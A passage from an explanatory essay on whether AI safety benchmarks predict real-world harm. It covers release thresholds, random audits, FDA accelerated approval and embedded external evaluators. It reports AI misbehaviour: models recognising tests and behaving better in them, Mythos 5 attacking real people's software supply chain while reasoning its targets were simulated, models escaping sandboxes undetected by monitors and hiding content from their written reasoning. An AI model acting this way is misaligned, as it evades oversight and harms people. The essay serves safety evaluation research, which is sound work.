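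|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4.84 | 3% | 0.4% | 97% |
| 0.60 | 2.94 | 14% | 6% | 80% |
| 0.90 | 1.85 | 27% | 16% | 57% |

Even a benchmark with an R-squared of 0.90 would leave more than half of the changes undecided.

The 10% risk applies to a change exactly at the threshold. Most released changes score higher, so with an R-squared of 0.60 only about 5% of them fail to improve the outcome. Schultzberg warns that teams can lose this margin if they keep revising a change until its score just passes.

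### Turning the rule into a limit on harm

This rule limits the chance that the outcome gets worse at all, but a developer also cares how much worse harm might get. One way to adapt the rule is to choose a tolerance *t*, the largest acceptable rise in the harm rate, and release a model only if a larger rise is sufficiently unlikely. Lower figures are now better on both measures, so the change in the benchmark failure rate must be at or below:

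release threshold = *ᾱ* + (*t* − *β̄* − *z*√*V*) × Var(*a*)/Cov(*α*, *β*)

Here *z* is 1.28 for a 10% risk and 2.33 for a 1% risk.

This example uses the six invented updates that illustrated the corrections for noise. After the full correction, the true changes had variances of 6 for the benchmark and 24 for harm, with a covariance of 7. The benchmark's error variance was 4, and both measures changed by −1 on average. Var(*a*) is therefore 6 + 4, or 10, and *V* is 24 − 7²/10, or 19.1.

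| Tolerated rise in harm per 100,000 | Benchmark change required, 10% risk | Benchmark change required, 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.6 points | −14.1 points |
| 5 | −0.4 points | −7.0 points |

A developer who tolerated no rise in harm would have released none of the six updates on the score alone, because the largest improvement was 5 points and the threshold was 7.6. If the current model fails only 5% of the prompts, it cannot improve by 7.6 points. With a tolerance of 5 per 100,000 and a 10% risk, three of the six would pass. These thresholds treat the variances as known, although six updates are far too few to estimate them.

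Tolerances add up from one release to the next. Ten releases that each raise harm by 5 per 100,000 would raise it by 50, and each could pass the rule. A developer can prevent this by limiting the harm rate itself instead of the change per release, but then needs to know the current rate. In the example, a benchmark-based prediction of one change has a standard deviation of about 4.4 per 100,000. If the developer releases four updates in a row without measuring harm, and the prediction errors are independent, the uncertainty about the current rate grows to about 8.7.

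### How the rule cuts off its own evidence

Under Schultzberg's rule, only changes with middling scores go to an A/B test. The company relies on the benchmark to release high-scoring changes straight to all users, so it never estimates their effect on the outcome.

If the relationship between benchmark score and harm is the same at all scores, the tested changes are enough to estimate it, but they cannot show whether it holds above the release threshold. Schultzberg proves that the data from the tested changes are compatible with any proportion of bad releases, from none to all.

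In a simulation, a company considers 150 changes each round and releases about 19 of them without a test, under a rule designed to keep bad releases to at most 10%. At first, about 6% are bad. From the seventh round, any true benchmark gain beyond 2 points brings no further benefit to users, as might happen if developers learned to raise the score without improving the product. The proportion of bad releases then rises to 31%, or about six per round.

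Schultzberg compared two ways of detecting the problem. The first checks whether the changes that go to A/B tests still have the predicted outcomes. The second also runs A/B tests on a random 40% of the changes that the rule would have released without them.

| Data used | Runs in which the alarm detected the problem | Runs with a false alarm beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A/B tests | 1.7% | 4.7% |
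| Random audits of releases | 96% | 2.5% |

The ordinary tests produced more false alarms than detections. The audits typically detected the problem 3.5 rounds after it began. A company that used the audit results only to update its thresholds, with no alarm to stop automatic releases, made fewer bad releases than one with no audits, but 36% of its releases were still bad. By then, no rule based on the benchmark alone could have kept that share below 21%.

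An AI developer has one advantage over this company because it keeps records of live conversations and can grade a sample of them for harm after any release. The audit still needs a control group, which the developer can get by keeping a small random share of users on the old model for a few weeks. Schultzberg points out that such audits run alongside the release and do not delay it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of harm from 5 to 10 per 100,000, the developer would have to grade about 470,000 replies from each group.

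An AI developer's main disadvantage is that it has few releases. Auditing 40% of 19 releases a round for 3.5 rounds takes about 27 audits. At the pace of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, that many audits would take more than five years. A developer with so few releases would need to audit every one and treat each large miss as a reason to stop relying on the benchmark.

### Why the next model may be different

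Schultzberg's rule can also fail when nothing has changed over time. In another simulation, one in five changes belonged to a hidden second group, in which the benchmark was more weakly related to the outcome. The estimated R-squared (0.34) was close to the true value (0.33), but 26% of the releases were bad instead of the promised 10%. For an AI developer, the second group might be releases that add a new ability.

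A test can also miss abilities that a model already has. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one kind of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. If users discover such methods after release, harm can rise while the model and its benchmark score stay the same.

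New uses can also raise overall harm, even when the benchmark correctly predicts harm in existing uses. Suppose a new release lowers harm in ordinary chat from 20 to 10 replies per 100,000, as the benchmark predicted. The release can also operate a computer, a new use that makes up a tenth of its replies and is harmful in 200 of every 100,000. The overall harm rate is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 200 = 29 per 100,000, which is 45% higher than before.

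### Models that recognise tests

A release may behave better in tests than in use. When a developer compares two releases, this difference cancels out only if it is the same size for both, and it will not be if the newer release recognises the test more often than its predecessor.

Suppose two releases each fail 10% of the prompts they take for real requests and 2% of those they recognise as tests. The old release recognises the benchmark 30% of the time, so its failure rate is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 2%, or 7.6%. The new one recognises it 80% of the time, so its failure rate is 3.6%. The score improves by 4 points although the new release behaves no better with users. In the example with a tolerance of 5 and a 10% risk, that would be enough for release.

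Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could recognise tests. They showed separate copies of the model complete records of its work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The tests covered scheming, cheating on tasks, programming, mathematics and general questions.

| Source of the record | Classified as a test |
|---|---|
| Standard tests (six groups) | 98.9% to 100% |
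| Simulated deployment | 5.12% |
| Live ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% |

The model relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. Many of its mistakes on live traffic involved users who were informally testing the model or wanted help with school assignments.

These figures measure what the model can do when asked, not what it thinks about while working. In the scheming tests, GPT-5.2 mentioned being evaluated in its written reasoning in 27% of cases, compared with 0.018% in live traffic. The comparison also left out Challenging Prompts, the benchmark OpenAI paired with harm rates. Its prompts come from real conversations, so they may be harder to recognise as tests than exam questions are.

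Models seem to be quickly getting better at recognizing tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

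A model's awareness that it is being tested matters less if it does not affect behaviour. Anthropic examined models' internal activity during its own audits and found signs that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A developer would need to know both the direction and the size of the effect to correct a benchmark score.

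The effect can go in either direction. During an AISI test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test through their software supply chain. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often justified such attacks by reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said real people would be harmed. The paper advises evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation.

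Simulated deployment reduces the problem, since GPT-5.2 rated the simulated conversations no more test-like than real ones. Developers would have to repeat that check for each new model, because a later one may detect differences that GPT-5.2 did not.

Measurements of harm in live use may become less reliable too. To check for misconduct such as lying about tools, OpenAI's graders read the model's written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that several properties that make models easier to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. For example, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about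 six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although AISI did not measure how often they do so in ordinary use.

If a grader missed more misconduct in each new release, the benchmark scores and the deployment measurements would share that error, and the benchmark would seem to predict an improvement that had not happened. Williams and colleagues have limited evidence on how much it helps graders to read the model's written reasoning. Their predictions of misconduct from public conversations were off by an average factor of 2.5 when graders could read the reasoning and 3.1 when they could not, but this difference may be due to chance.

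### Harms too rare or severe to count

Ordinary monitoring cannot validate a benchmark as a predictor of a catastrophe that has never happened. A record without catastrophes is also weak evidence of safety. If 30 comparable releases have caused none, the risk per release could still be as high as 9.5% at the usual 95% confidence level.

Developers can study some rare harms by sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the imbalance, as Williams and colleagues suggest. Suppose a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, and a filter can pick out the riskiest 0.1% of conversations, which contain 90% of the failures. The failure rate in that group is 9 per 100,000, so grading 100,000 of them would reveal about nine failures. Multiplying the measured rate by 0.1% gives 0.9 per ten million, close to the true rate. The developer would need to filter 100 million conversations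 but grade only a thousandth of them. The method cannot find failures that the filter misses, and it fails if a new ability creates a danger that old conversations never trigger.

Another approach is to count events that would have to come before a catastrophe, as drug developers do when they watch for a lengthened QTc interval. One such event is a model escaping from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. 凤凰网 adds that AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and that the model refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. A developer tracking this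 measure would have to decide whether to count refusals, since a model that refuses more often can be safer overall even if its attempts succeed more often.

Such events are frequent enough to compare between releases, and the developer could check whether sandbox tests predict escapes in real use. The last step, from an escape to a catastrophe, would still rest on argument. Stress tests are also better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. A model that completes a dangerous task clearly has the ability, but a model may fail on purpose or because evaluators haven't found the right method.

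Barnett and Thiergart think that tests could in principle rule out some misuse by people, if evaluators are better than attackers at finding a model's dangerous abilities. Evaluators might have that advantage if they alone could use a version without safety training. They would lose it if someone stole or published the model's files. The argument does not cover a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no evaluator had found. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that milder abilities will always give warning of dangerous ones, since both could first appear in the same release.

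For these harms, a stress test is therefore more useful for rejecting a release than for approving it. A developer who approves a model based on a stress test relies on safeguards and on assumptions about how the harm would happen, and no trial-level R-squared can replace them.

### Provisional approval in medicine

Since 1992, the US FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves an unproven surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw approval if that trial fails.

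The HIV drug indinavir is one of the successes. The FDA approved it in 1996 based on laboratory measures, including the number of immune cells in patients' blood. In a trial published the next year, adding it to two older drugs roughly halved the rate of AIDS or death.

The FDA granted bevacizumab (Avastin) accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed tumour growth. Later trials found a smaller delay and no improvement in survival, and the FDA revoked that approval in 2011.

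Correction took much longer for Makena, a hormone injection approved in 2011 to prevent premature birth. The confirmatory trial recruited slowly, partly because American women could already get the drug. Its results, released in 2019, showed neither fewer premature births nor healthier babies, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

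An AI developer could follow the same sequence. Before release, it would publish the benchmark score, the harm rate it predicts, the size of the follow-up sample and the result that would lead it to withdraw the model. It would also set up a control group before moving everyone to the new model, because forming one afterwards would be difficult, as it was in Makena's trial. For common harms, the follow-up would be much faster than in medicine, since a large chatbot produces millions of replies a day. Most of the work would be grading them. Provisional release makes little sense for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them.

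Medicine also looks for harms that no trial was designed to measure. Weidinger and colleagues describe how reports to a US database of adverse events helped reveal myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. Health authorities then issued a warning and changed the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. Weidinger and colleagues want AI developers to similarly use what they learn after release to inform their tests.

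### Who could run the follow-up?

Drug companies run most confirmatory trials themselves, but a regulator can demand the trials and examine the data. AI developers hold the deployment records, and outside testing is largely voluntary. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model without giving it to the institute, the first time it had bypassed the institute.

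Testing the finished model from outside would not be enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures and monitoring as much as on the model, and that some arise inside the company long before release. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, therefore wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees.

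OpenAI has begun to admit outside researchers. In November 2026, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside the company, investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the project closest to validating a benchmark. Over six weeks, Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.

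The terms of an evaluator's access matter as much as the access itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's account of its terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may say how such removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

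Critics say this falls short of what OpenAI promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and their planned work. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so they are not designed to measure harm among the public.

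Validating a benchmark would require less access than Apollo wants, but for longer. An assessor would need to draw random samples of live replies from every release, have them graded independently, and publish the harm rates beside benchmark scores recorded before release. The assessor could do this inside the company, so private conversations would never leave it. A visit of six weeks or four months would cover one or two releases, so the arrangement would have to last for years. It would also have to continue when results were unfavourable, and a developer can guarantee that only by giving up the right to end it.
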